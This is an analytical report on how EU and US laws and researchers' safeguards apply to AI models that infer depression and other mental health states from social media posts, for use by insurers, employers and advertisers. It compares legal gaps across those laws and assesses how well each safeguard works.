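The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains the clearest rule about advertising. Article 26(3) forbids platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even if they consent. A separate rule bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with any personal data to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

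The ban covers advertisements that platforms show on their own services, and it exempts small companies. It does not stop anyone from selling a depression score to an insurer, although the GDPR probably does.

It also works better against labelled audience segments than against a delivery system that only learns who is likely to buy. After C-252/21, the platform cannot defend itself by saying it never meant to infer illness. But a complainant would have to show that the system's data reveal something about users' health, even though the system computes only the chance of a purchase. Whether they do probably depends on how closely that prediction correlates with illness, which outsiders can't check.

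### Exploitation, manipulation and social scoring

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and it has banned several practices since 2 February 2025. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these bans, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

One ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system substantially distorts someone's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines count long-term mental impairments as disabilities, so lasting depression could qualify but a week of low mood would not. They explicitly exclude loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them. A 15-year-old is covered because of her age, whatever her mood, so the conduct Sarah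 Wynn-Williams alleged would be easier to challenge under this ban than the same treatment of an adult.

A separate ban on manipulation protects everyone. The guidelines' example is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions in order to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy, which is very close to emotional targeting. But the ban requires significant harm, which an overpriced herbal remedy may not cause. The guidelines also describe a system closer to the woman's case, which manipulates mentally disabled people into buying products with unrealistic promises about mental health. According to the guidelines, this is likely to cause significant psychological and financial harm.

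*Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* says the Act does not concern scoring for advertising at all. That is true of ordinary scoring by users' preferences, as the Commission also accepts, but not of all advertising.

The ban on social scoring fits the sale to a life insurer better. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, which include health according to the European Commission's guidelines. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A score computed from a year of posts to friends meets the first part of that test. In one of the guidelines' examples, a life insurer obtains a person's spending records from a bank, and an AI system uses them to recommend refusing cover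 or charging a higher premium. Posts about cancelled evenings seem at least as remote from life insurance as bank records.

Depression affects mortality, and the guidelines accept lawful underwriting, but the relevance of an illness to an insurer does not make every source of evidence about it acceptable. For example, EU consumer credit law forbids lenders to use special category data or information from social networks when they assess a borrower. The guidelines mention no equivalent rule for life insurers.

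### Emotions at work and school

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this ban as covering hardly any software that analyses staff messages or pupils' essays for signs of distress, although the wording appears to include such software.

The ban does not mention biometric data, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices, gestures or typing patterns. The Commission argues that the ban should match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, and so reads it as limited to biometric data too. Under its guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from keystrokes but not software that infers them from written text to define the tone of an article.

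If the user with the bike lights types "Cancelled on my friends again" on a work laptop, the employer may not use software that infers sadness from the pauses between keystrokes, but the ban does not cover software that infers it from the words.

The text example concerns an article's tone, not its writer's state of mind, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover inferences about the writer. But the Commission's reasoning applies to both, because words are not biometric data. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also limits the ban to biometric data, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* interprets the guidelines as excluding written text from the ban. The Court of Justice could still take the ban literally and apply it to text.

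There would be good reasons to extend the ban to text. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition has limited reliability and works poorly across cultures and situations, and that workers and students are in a weak position. Models that analyze text have the same problems, as the results for Black Americans' Facebook posts suggest. The main argument against extending the ban is that covering all text could also catch harmless tools that sort messages by tone.

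The ban does not clearly cover depression, even when the software uses faces or voices. Depression is a lasting condition, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish moods from emotions. However, an employer could not use the medical exception by calling its software a wellbeing programme, because under the guidelines the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress and burnout.

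An employer in Lyon could not lawfully score staff for depression from their messages without an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. Workers' consent would rarely be enough, because people who depend on an employer cannot easily refuse.

### Insurance and the postponed rules

The AI Act classifies systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Insurers may use these systems, but the systems must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain what this covers. A depression score that helps an insurer decide whether to accept an applicant, or on what terms, would count. A developer can sometimes claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Adding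 a human reviewer does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. Health insurance includes sickness and accident cover, so the rules probably apply to many policies that pay people who cannot work.

The high-risk category does not cover claims management, so an insurer could use a model to search a claimant's posts for signs of recovery without meeting the category's requirements. Yet claims management is where insurers are known to read posts.

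The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance and employment. The law firm Cooley's overview, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. Systems in use before the deadline are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. An insurer could therefore introduce a scoring system in autumn 2027 and run it for years without meeting them.

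The Omnibus left the existing bans in place and added new ones on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The definition changes Cooley describes concern safety components in products, not biometric data or emotion recognition, so the gap for text remains. Another provision allows developers to use special category data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. A developer might need that permission to check whether a depression score treats people with mental illness unfairly.

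The new regulation amends EU laws on AI, aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, according to the citation in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the person. This change could affect scores for pseudonymous Reddit accounts, but not for people who post under their own names.

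### Health privacy and the Federal Trade Commission

If the woman lives in Seattle, HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, does not cover the company that scored her, though many people would expect it to. The law applies to health insurers, most health care providers, the firms that process their claims, and their contractors. A therapist's note that she was awake until four is protected health information, but the same words in a Facebook post are not. HIPAA does not cover life and disability insurers either. *The AI Threat to Privacy*, a legal handout, lists HIPAA among several federal laws that apply only to certain sectors or types of data.

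The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. Its 2023 case against BetterHelp concerned disclosed data and rested on deception, because the company had promised to keep its customers' health information private. The company in Seattle made no such promise to the woman.

The Commission would have to argue instead that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The nearest precedent is its 2024 action against the location data company Gravy Analytics. The Commission alleged that Gravy unfairly sold sensitive characteristics, including health decisions, that it had derived from people's movements. The woman's case is nearly the same, except that it involves posts instead of movements. But Gravy settled,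 so no court tested the argument.

Recent proposals for a federal privacy law would cover inferred data, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, but Congress has not passed one, so the woman has no rights under them.

### States that name inferences

Washington State does give her rights. Its My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers information about a person's past, present or future mental health. This expressly includes information that a company infers from non-health data, such as by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide something the person asked for. It also needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell them. She can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

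The company would point to the act's exemption for publicly available information, which probably covers her posts but not the score, because she never made the conclusion public. Daniel Solove, an American privacy law scholar, rejects this kind of defence altogether. Slides for the Privacy Law Salon (2026) call it "wrong both normatively and legally". That is too strong as a description of American state laws, several of which contain such an exemption.

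Washington's act also exempts data that federal financial privacy law or the state's insurance privacy rules govern. The company could not sell the score without her authorisation, but an insurer that already held it might fall under different rules.

Colorado's privacy rules cover "sensitive data inferences", which IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* illustrates with a company that deduces someone's religion from a visit to a mosque. Without consent, a company must delete such an inference within 24 hours and may not sell it. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2025 goes further. It bans companies above a certain size from selling sensitive data, even with the person's consent, and this includes data they use to identify someone's mental health status. People in states without such laws have far less protection.

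### American employers and insurers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may be the strongest federal obstacle to selling the score. It regulates companies that supply information about people for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make the information as accurate as possible, and they need a person's consent to give medical information to an insurer or employer. A buyer who rejects someone because of the information must tell that person. The act defines medical information to include mental health information that comes from the person concerned, which arguably covers a score computed from posts.

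In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had marketed profiles, drawn partly from social networks, to employers without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The act does much less to restrict data sold only for advertising. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the act to many more data brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

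An employer who rejected the woman because of the score would probably also break the Americans with Disabilities Act. The act protects people whom an employer regards as having an impairment, as well as those who have one, so the employer could not defend itself by showing that the score was wrong. Employers may not carry out medical examinations before making a job offer, and a test meant to reveal mental illness probably counts as one. She would have difficulty finding out that the employer had used a score. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

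The disability act does not stop insurers from classifying risks in ways that are consistent with state law, unless they use this exception as a pretext to evade the act. Whether a life insurer may use the score therefore depends mostly on state insurance rules, such as those in New York and Colorado, and on whether the insurer can justify it statistically.

### Why inference strains privacy law

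Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that inference undermines both consent and the special protection of sensitive data. Most privacy laws assume that a company tells people what it collects and they then decide whether to accept. Solove's example is the American retailer Target, which reportedly used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to identify pregnant customers. The customers knew that Target could see what they bought, but not that their purchases revealed a pregnancy.

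People also cannot weigh the risk in advance, because nobody knows what future models will be able to infer. Someone who complained about insomnia on Reddit in 2015 could not have expected a general language model to fill in a depression questionnaire from those posts ten years later.

Consent also fails to protect people whose data was never used to train a model. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) describes how companies can use machine learning to combine many people's data and make predictions. The emergency patients who shared their Facebook posts agreed to join a study, but a model trained on their words could score anyone who writes in English.

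Solove concludes that laws on sensitive data face a problem whether or not they recognise inferences. If a law protects only data that directly state an illness, a company can avoid it by inferring the illness from other data. If the law also protects any data from which someone could infer an illness, nearly all data become sensitive, and companies would need explicit consent to store even a shopping list.

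This dilemma is real for a company that could infer depression from the posts it holds but has not. It is much less of a problem once the company has made the inference, because a law can protect the resulting score without protecting every post behind it, as Washington's does. The Court of Justice may have made things harder for itself, because its broad wording about indirect deduction could also cover the posts. In that case, Article 9 would also burden suicide prevention and ordinary research.

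The argument about consent applies most strongly to platforms that get general permission to personalise their services, but the company that copied the woman's posts never asked her permission. Rights to opt out or delete data would not help her much either. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* discusses the argument that individuals cannot do what such rights require of them because of how the data broker industry is designed. Even if she got her score deleted, the company could compute it again from the same posts.

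### Regulating the use or the inference

Solove has long argued that the law should regulate uses of data by their harm and risk, not by whether the data are sensitive. A legislature could, for example, forbid life insurers from basing prices on any inferred mental health condition, whatever the source of the inference. Some laws already work this way. Maryland banned food retailers from using personal data to charge customers different prices, effective 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others' secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026). The ban applies even if the data are public or seem harmless.

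A law that only restricts how mental health scores are used does not stop anyone from compiling them, and the scores can leak or be sold in countries without such a law. Legislators also have to anticipate each harmful use. Some harms are hard to prove, since an overcharged customer may never find out why.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They noted that European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data used in an analysis but much less over the conclusions. Under their proposal, a company would have to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them. These are inferences that are hard to verify and either invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation. The company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable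 for the purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

A depression score sold to an insurer would do badly on all three points. The models tested on Facebook posts would be hard to call reliable, especially for Black users. The question about purpose matters more in the long run, because without it a company could satisfy the test by improving its model. The proposal doesn't specify how reliable a model must be, and it depends on someone checking the company's justification.

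A rule on how inferences are used looks more practical for insurers and employers. They make identifiable decisions, insurers already file information with regulators, and a ban would apply to all competitors at once. A duty to justify inferences would add more for data brokers, because they sell the inferences. Both remedies work badly against an advertising system that only predicts who will buy and never labels anyone as depressed.

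### The woman's case under each law

| Law | Likely outcome | Main gap or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Inferring, using or selling the score without explicit consent is unlawful | No ruling yet on a statistical score from posts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Platforms may not use the score to choose advertisements, even with consent | Systems that predict purchases without a health label |
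| AI Act, exploitation and manipulation | Banned if the score serves to distort her behaviour and significant harm is likely | Short-lived low mood and minor financial harm |
| AI Act, social scoring | Good argument against use by a life insurer | Lawful underwriting remains allowed |
| AI Act, emotions at work and school | Probably does not apply to text | The Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission |
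| AI Act, high-risk systems | Life and health insurers may use the score if they meet the requirements, from December 2027 | Claims handling and older systems |
| HIPAA | Does not apply to the company | Posts and scores outside health care |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Commission could call the sale unfair | No court has tested the argument |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Selling to an insurer or employer triggers strict duties and probably requires her consent | Sale for advertising |
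| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Sale requires her signed authorisation | Exemptions for public information and insurance data |
| Colorado and Maryland privacy laws | Colorado requires consent to keep or sell the inference; Maryland bans its sale | Only residents of those states benefit |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | An employer may not reject her because of the score, even a false one | She may never learn of it, and insurers have an exception |

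## Which safeguards do researchers and developers propose, and do they work?

Researchers who build models that infer mental health often publish conditions for their use, such as asking for consent, involving a clinician and keeping the scores from insurers. Most of these conditions restrain only people who intend to follow them. A safeguard can stop other people when someone controls access to what they need, such as the posts or a model that runs on a company's servers. General language models have weakened that control, because anyone can download one and have it fill in a depression questionnaire based on someone's posts.

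| Safeguard | Misuse it could stop | Who can enforce it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use limits in licences and contracts | An insurer using a released model or dataset | The owner or provider | Using another model |
| Platform terms | A data company scoring a platform's users | The platform | Scraping the posts |
| Telling people about the score | Secret scoring | Regulators, where a law requires notice | Saying nothing |
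| Separate consent | Scoring people who never agreed | Ethics boards, for some research | Pressure to agree |
| Oversight by clinicians | Automatic action on a wrong score | Clinics and professional bodies | A reviewer who works for the insurer |
| "Not a diagnosis" | A clinic treating a score as a diagnosis | Clinics and medical regulators | Having no need of a diagnosis |
| Publishing only group figures | Readers looking up one person | The researchers | Individual scores behind the figures |
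| Withholding models and data | Reuse of a specialised model | The researchers | A general language model |

### Promises in recent papers

Utsa, whose classifier looks for anxiety in Reddit posts, sets five conditions for using such a tool. Operators should get explicit consent separate from a platform's terms of service, state how accurate the tool is, provide human oversight and a way to contest results, and connect people to support such as crisis lines. The fifth condition is protection against use of the results in employment, insurance or education.

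Other researchers propose weaker restrictions. Xu and colleagues oppose high-stakes use without human oversight, clinical validation and other safeguards. Manduru and Domeniconi say that their system's predictions should not replace a professional's assessment or be used to support decisions such as whether to intervene over suicide risk. Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, compare people who say they have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with people who say they are autistic, and state that they do not try to screen or diagnose individuals.

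These are reasonable requests, but they are made in research papers, and a company does not agree to them by copying a paper's method.

### Licences, data agreements and company policies

A use limit is a rule, licence or contract term that restricts what people may do with a model, dataset or score. Utsa asks for protection against insurers and employers, but also promises to release the code and the trained model under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. An insurer could run the model on applicants' posts without breaching the licence.

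A stricter licence would give Utsa grounds to sue, but Utsa would first have to find out what the insurer was doing on its own computers. The insurer could also train its own version, because the dataset is public and the whole computation took Utsa about four hours on a workstation without a graphics card.

Data agreements are a stronger safeguard because the data holder can check who is asking before sharing anything. *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) recommends that anyone who receives sensitive data accept the same protections as the team that collected them. Recipients may also need approval from their own ethics board. The paper's example is MIMIC-III, a database of hospital admissions whose users must first show a certificate of training in human subjects research.

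An insurer could not easily get a dataset on those terms, but the terms seem to weaken as researchers reuse the data. In *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023) found that 47 of 129 papers relied on data others had collected. Many of the 47 cited the original dataset but left out how the researchers stored, altered or shared their own copy. This was especially common with the eRisk collections. The omission does not prove that anyone broke the terms, but it makes a breach hard to detect.

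Companies that run language models on their own servers can forbid a use, examine requests, and cut off customers who ignore the ban. However, a request to answer question 16 of a depression questionnaire from someone's posts looks the same whether it comes from a clinic or an insurer. A provider can also withdraw a model entirely, but this affects honest researchers as much as anyone. Xu and colleagues could not exactly repeat an earlier experiment because the official service for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had closed.

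This supervision does not cover downloadable models, even those released with a list of prohibited uses, such as Google's Gemma 3. Alibaba released Qwen3, the model that Rizwan and colleagues ran locally, under a licence that does not restrict what it is used for. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a small downloadable model was less accurate than a commercial one, but not by enough to deter an advertiser who can profit from weakly predictive scores.

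### What platforms forbid

X, formerly Twitter, prohibits developers in its *Restricted use cases* from deriving, inferring or storing information about a user's health, which includes depression scores. Developers may still analyse posts in aggregate if they store no personal data, such as user names or account numbers. X's *Developer Agreement* requires a user's express opt-in consent before developers match X data to a customer database or email list. Developers who lose access must delete all X data within ten business days. Twitter had a similar rule by 2018, when it said that it prohibited developers from inferring sensitive information.

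Under these terms, an insurer would breach its contract with X by computing the score, and it could not attach the score to an applicant who had not agreed to the match. X can also enforce the terms by ending access, which is quicker than a lawsuit. Facebook used the same power when it stopped Admiral's plan to price car insurance from people's posts. But Admiral had announced its plan, and a developer who computes scores on its own servers and sells them quietly is hard for the platform to detect.

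Scraping is a bigger weakness. X forbids it, along with profiling users without consent, but X can't revoke developer access from someone who never applied for it. Gulino and Petrucci's collection of Reddit posts shows how much two people with a scraper can gather. Platforms can slow scrapers down and sometimes sue them, but can rarely be sure of catching them all.

The developer rule also does not apply to X itself. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a passage of X's privacy policy in which the company says it may use the information it collects to infer details about users, such as their age range. By the site's reading, the policy lets X use sensitive personal information for this purpose where the law allows. X is the company best placed to estimate its users' mental health, and it has not promised them what it requires developers to promise, though the policy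 is not evidence that X makes such estimates.

The rule does not distinguish between an insurer and a hospital, so, read literally, it would also stop a clinic from scoring the tweets of patients who had asked for it.

### Telling people and asking them

Utsa suggests telling people that the anxiety classifier has 93 per cent precision and 86 per cent sensitivity, and that it misses 14 per cent of cases. The first figure would mislead them, because precision would be much lower in a general population. An honest notice would have to give the share of flagged people like the reader who turn out to be anxious, which nobody has measured. Xu and colleagues propose telling people, more simply, that the system simulates their questionnaire answers from old posts and does not make a diagnosis.

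When researchers cannot contact everyone whose posts they collect, Benton and colleagues recommend a public statement on the team's website that describes the data, the protections and the planned analyses, and lets people opt out by sending in their account name. I doubt many people would find it, since hardly anyone searches university websites to see whether a depression study includes them. People who opt out must also tell the team which account is theirs. The statement is more useful to journalists and regulators, who can later compare what the team did with what it said.

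Notifying people that a model is scoring their mental health would prevent secret scoring if everyone did it, but a company that profits from secrecy will notify them only if the law requires it.

Consent goes further, since a person can refuse. Utsa calls for consent when someone puts a tool into use, but did not seek it from the Reddit users whose posts trained the classifier. Utsa treated the study as outside the US rules on human subjects because the posts were public and stripped of user names. Benton and colleagues accept that nobody can get individual consent from millions of people, but advise getting it wherever possible. Ajmani and colleagues found several papers from 2015 to 2022 in which researchers argued that asking social media users to take part could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no justification for this claim, and being able to decline a request normally protects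 people against coercion.

Smaller studies show that asking people for consent is practical. *The Data Hazards of Mental Health Prediction* (Di Cara and Haworth, 2023) describes using tweets from members of Children of the 90s, a long-running study of families around Bristol. The participants agreed to share their tweets and had answered mental health questionnaires for years, so the team can compare their posts with how they say they feel.

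Di Cara and Haworth also suggest building consent into the model by making it depend on information that only the user can supply. Suppose a model needed both a person's posts and that person's answers to three questions. A company without the answers could fill in average ones and still use whatever the posts revealed. The safeguard would therefore be weak if the posts carried most of the information, as they did in the Facebook study of hospital patients. If the answers carried most of it, the clinic could ask the questions without using the posts.

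Data donation, as in the study of teenagers' Instagram messages, is a stronger version of the same idea, because the researchers could not have got the private messages without it. It does not protect public posts, which a company can copy without asking.

Even real consent can fail to protect people when one side has power over the other. An insurer could offer a discount to applicants who let it read their posts. Healthy people with cheerful profiles would accept first, so those who refused would cost the insurer more on average. The insurer would then have a reason to charge them more, and eventually few applicants could afford to refuse.

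### Clinicians and support

A clinician can correct a wrong score by talking to the person. De Choudhury, who has built such models for more than a decade, raises problems missing from the shorter disclaimers. A classifier that predicts schizophrenia relapses with 85 per cent accuracy may still not help a clinician make a decision about an individual patient. Clinicians may trust a model too much or too little, and may have to learn how it works on top of their other duties. It is also unclear when a warning obliges them to intervene. In the introduction to a 2026 scoping review, Bleuze writes that studies validating the clinical usefulness of language models' mental health predictions are lacking.

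Human oversight protects the person being scored only if the overseer's job is to help that person. Professional qualifications don't guarantee this, since a doctor employed by a disability insurer is qualified, and so were some of the people at schools who received Gaggle's alerts. Papers that call for human oversight in their ethics sections rarely specify whose interests the overseer should serve.

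Utsa's demand for connected support has a similar gap. The suggested examples are crisis hotlines, peer support and teletherapy, but teletherapy is also a business. A company that sells online counselling could score strangers' posts, advertise to people with high scores and say that it had linked detection to care. BetterHelp's use of therapy data to find new customers suggests that this is plausible. The condition would also need to bar anyone from profiting from the referral.

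### Why "not a diagnosis" does not bind an insurer

Utsa describes the classifier as "screening, not diagnosis" and says that people it flags need a professional assessment. This is good advice in a clinic, where it should stop doctors from prescribing based on a score alone and may reassure people who have just received one.

A clinician who diagnoses someone judges that this particular person has an illness, and is accountable for mistakes. Advertisers and insurers only need to find a group that will, on average, buy more or cost more to insure, and a score can do this even if it is wrong about most of the people it flags. An insurer could therefore charge that group more while agreeing that it had diagnosed nobody.

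Some of the features that make a score useful for screening also make it useful for pricing insurance. Utsa reports that the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the posts it rates at 30 per cent come from an anxiety forum. Utsa recommends using them for "risk stratification", sorting people into bands so that those at most risk get attention first. Underwriters also sort applicants into bands, so they would want calibrated probabilities too, though Utsa's would first need adjusting to a population where anxiety is rarer.

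The disclaimer can even help a seller. A data broker could truthfully print "not a medical diagnosis" on a list of people who seem depressed. In Europe, the list would probably still fall under the rules on health data, but elsewhere the disclaimer might make it less clear whether such rules apply.

Wording that named the prohibited decisions would be more useful, such as "Nobody may use this score to set a premium, choose an advertisement or reject an applicant." An insurer would find it harder to accept that wording and still use the score in those ways. But such a limit on use is binding only in a licence, a contract or a law.

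### Publishing only group figures

Rizwan and colleagues started with about 1.28 million tweets from 792 users who had announced a diagnosis of ADHD or autism. Two models, one of them Qwen3 running on the team's own computers, picked out tweets in which people seemed to describe symptoms of depression. A third model scored each of these tweets for nine symptoms, including fatigue and suicidal thoughts. The team averaged the scores for each of the 582 users with at least 20 such tweets, then compared the two groups. The autistic users wrote slightly more about suicidal thoughts, and the users with ADHD wrote slightly more about trouble concentrating and similar problems.

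The paper reports only the comparison, so readers cannot look up anyone's symptoms. But the team had to create a nine-symptom profile for each of the 582 accounts to make that comparison, and its promise covers only what it publishes. If the profiles leaked, or if another group followed the same steps with worse intentions, the result would be a table of individual people's symptoms.

X's exemption for aggregate analysis is stricter on this point, because it forbids storing any user names or other identifiers. That rule would be awkward for a study like this one, which needs per-person averages to keep the most frequent tweeters from dominating the result. A team could address most of the concern by replacing account names with temporary codes and deleting the individual averages once it had the group figures. The rule may not apply to Rizwan and colleagues, who took the tweets from a research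 archive and not from X.

Group figures can also hurt the people they describe. An insurer that read about suicidal language among autistic users could treat every autistic applicant as a worse risk. The comparison with ADHD users is not reliable enough to justify this. When the researchers checked their method against labels from another language model, a smaller share of the flagged tweets were real symptom reports among autistic users than among users with ADHD (29 against 47 per cent in one sample, 33 against 42 in the other).

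Reporting results for groups rather than individuals works best as a safeguard when the group is very large. De Choudhury describes a project with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, to estimate the number of suicides in the country each week. Official figures arrive one to two years late. The model combined social media and search data with health service, economic and weather data, and its weekly estimates had about half the error of a forecast based only on past deaths. A weekly national figure may help a government decide where to spend money, but an advertiser can't use it to learn about any individual.

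### Withholding models and data

Benton and colleagues point out that a label such as "probably depressed" can be sensitive even when every post behind it is public. They suggest restricting access to the labels, encrypting the drives, and keeping labels and posts in separate files that share only an anonymous code. For the most dangerous data, they mention computers not connected to any network. They also advise paraphrasing posts in publications, because a search for the exact words can lead to the author. They warn about linking accounts across sites, since someone may use their own name on Twitter and a pseudonym on a mental health forum, and a careless researcher who connected the two could reveal the illness to everyone who follows the named account.

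These precautions guard against leaks and carelessness. To prevent deliberate misuse, Di Cara and Haworth propose treating the trained model itself as sensitive and sharing it only with verified researchers whose studies have ethical approval.

Di Cara and Haworth examined their own work on tweets using Data Hazards, a project that Di Cara and Natalie Zelenka started in 2021. The project offers eleven warning labels for data science, modelled on the signs on dangerous chemicals, each with examples and possible precautions. Di Cara and Haworth asked workshop participants from different disciplines which labels fitted the work. The participants' choices included "Privacy", "Reinforces Existing Bias", "Ranks or Classifies People" and "Danger of Misuse".

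The exercise brings in people who may see risks that the researchers have missed, and it happens early enough to change a project. Its weakness is that nobody has to act on a label. One of the team's own precautions also looks doubtful. The team avoids putting a psychiatric label on anyone by predicting a position on a scale instead of whether someone has an illness. But a scale is better than a yes or no for ranking people, so an insurer could use it to put 10,000 applicants in order.

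Withholding a model makes sense when it contains scarce information, such as patterns learned from years of matched tweets and questionnaires. But it also keeps out people who would find faults. Di Cara and Haworth say that their cohort includes few people from ethnic minorities, and that they would love to test their models on data from elsewhere. Researchers exposed the failure of classifiers trained on a charity's Twitter followers by rebuilding other teams' methods and testing them on real patients. If every team withheld its work, researchers would find fewer such failures.

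### What ethics boards check and what papers disclose

University ethics boards review research on people, but there is a gap in their oversight of research on public posts. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) lists this gap as the first of three areas of tension. The second covers validity, data and machine learning, including whether a model measures the illness at all. The third covers the consequences for those affected, including risks from "bad or unaccountable actors". In a later summary of remedies, co-author De Choudhury says researchers should involve patients and clinicians in designing the models, agree on good methods and disclose them, and consider consequences that ethics boards do not.

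Experts disagree about what review boards cover. Benton and colleagues hold that observing people's activity online counts as research on human subjects, so a team must at least ask its board for an exemption. Ajmani and colleagues say the US rules are usually read as excluding public posts, and Utsa relied on that reading. Benton and colleagues mention that two anonymous reviewers of their paper contradicted each other on this point.

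Ajmani and colleagues measured how much researchers disclose. They checked 129 peer-reviewed papers from 2013 to 2022 that predict mental illness from social media against a list of 13 items. They drew up the list from earlier work and a first pass through the papers. Three of them coded ten papers together, then divided up the reading. Two members of the team had papers in the set.

| What the paper mentions | Share of the 129 papers |
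|---|---|
| Rules for including or excluding people | 96% |
| Changes to personal data, such as altered quotations | 81% |
| Whether the data are public or private | 71% |
| Possible harms | 50% |
| An ethics board | 39% |
| Terms for sharing data or models | 33% |
| Consent, or a reason for not seeking it | 24% |
| How the team stores the data | 9% |
| A plan to report back to the people studied | 8% |

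The items at the top are mostly what another team would need to repeat the experiment, while those at the bottom matter more to the people whose posts are in the dataset.

The figures measure only how often papers mention a safeguard. A paper that explained why it had not asked for consent counts towards the 24 per cent, so the share that actually obtained it could be much lower. A paper that obtained consent but did not say so is left out of the 24 per cent.

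The average paper mentioned 5.3 of the 13 items in 2013 and 6.8 in 2021 and 2022. Ajmani and colleagues project that the average will reach three quarters of the items by 2031. That may be optimistic because they measured growth from 2014, and a straight line from the 2013 average would get there nearer 2040. But the share of papers mentioning sharing terms rose from 11 to 83 per cent, which suggests that habits can change within a decade when journals and colleagues expect it.

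Better disclosure would help reviewers reject careless research, but it would not affect data brokers, which don't publish papers or have ethics boards.

### Should anyone build these models for individuals?

Eichstaedt makes the main case for these models, in the policy brief for Stanford HAI and in Brookings' *How to responsibly predict depression diagnoses using social media*. More than 30 million people in the United States may need mental health care they are not getting. A model could screen whole populations of consenting people without making them fill in a form, and doctors could follow up on the warning signs. Eichstaedt expects the best results from combining models, questionnaires and clinicians.

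Eichstaedt openly acknowledges the dangers. The Brookings article lists consumer marketers, insurance actuaries and intelligence operatives among those interested in the technique, and gives the hypothetical example of a person refused life insurance because of their public posts. The proposed safeguards are clearer rules on who may have the data and for what purpose, and tests for equal accuracy across races and genders.

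One objection is that many of those 30 million people do not need detecting. The figure covers people without treatment, some of whom know they are depressed but cannot find or afford a therapist. Screening also takes clinicians' time away from treatment. If all 10,000 adults in the earlier example took part and each of the 2,150 flags led to a 45-minute assessment, the assessments would take about 1,600 hours, roughly a year's work for one clinician, before anyone received treatment. Utsa calls detection without connected help "ethically indefensible", and a health service with long waiting lists would find it hard to provide that help.

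A second objection, which seems stronger to me, is that anyone who has a person's consent can ask them the nine questions of the PHQ-9. In Eichstaedt's comparison, the Facebook model roughly matched screening questionnaires, so a clinic would take on the risks of reading someone's posts to get a result it could have had in five minutes.

The objection is weaker for patients who need long-term monitoring. They may not notice a relapse coming, and a questionnaire records only how they are on the day they fill it in. De Choudhury and clinicians at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, have recruited more than 350 people with psychotic disorders who agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. A model trained on healthy periods detected 79 per cent of relapses a month ahead, with a specificity of 71 per cent.

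About 66 per cent of the model's warnings were right, but the formula for precision implies that around 40 per cent of the periods in the test were relapses, which is unusually high. For a patient who relapsed in one month out of twelve, only about one warning in five would be right. A warning that unreliable might still justify a phone call from a clinician who knows the patient, but it would be a terrible basis for an insurer's decision.

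The strictest position is that nobody should infer an individual's mental health from posts, and X's rule for developers comes close to this. A ban is easy to understand and does not depend on guessing how someone will later use a score. But it would also end the Northwell work and anything like it, against the wishes of patients who chose to take part.

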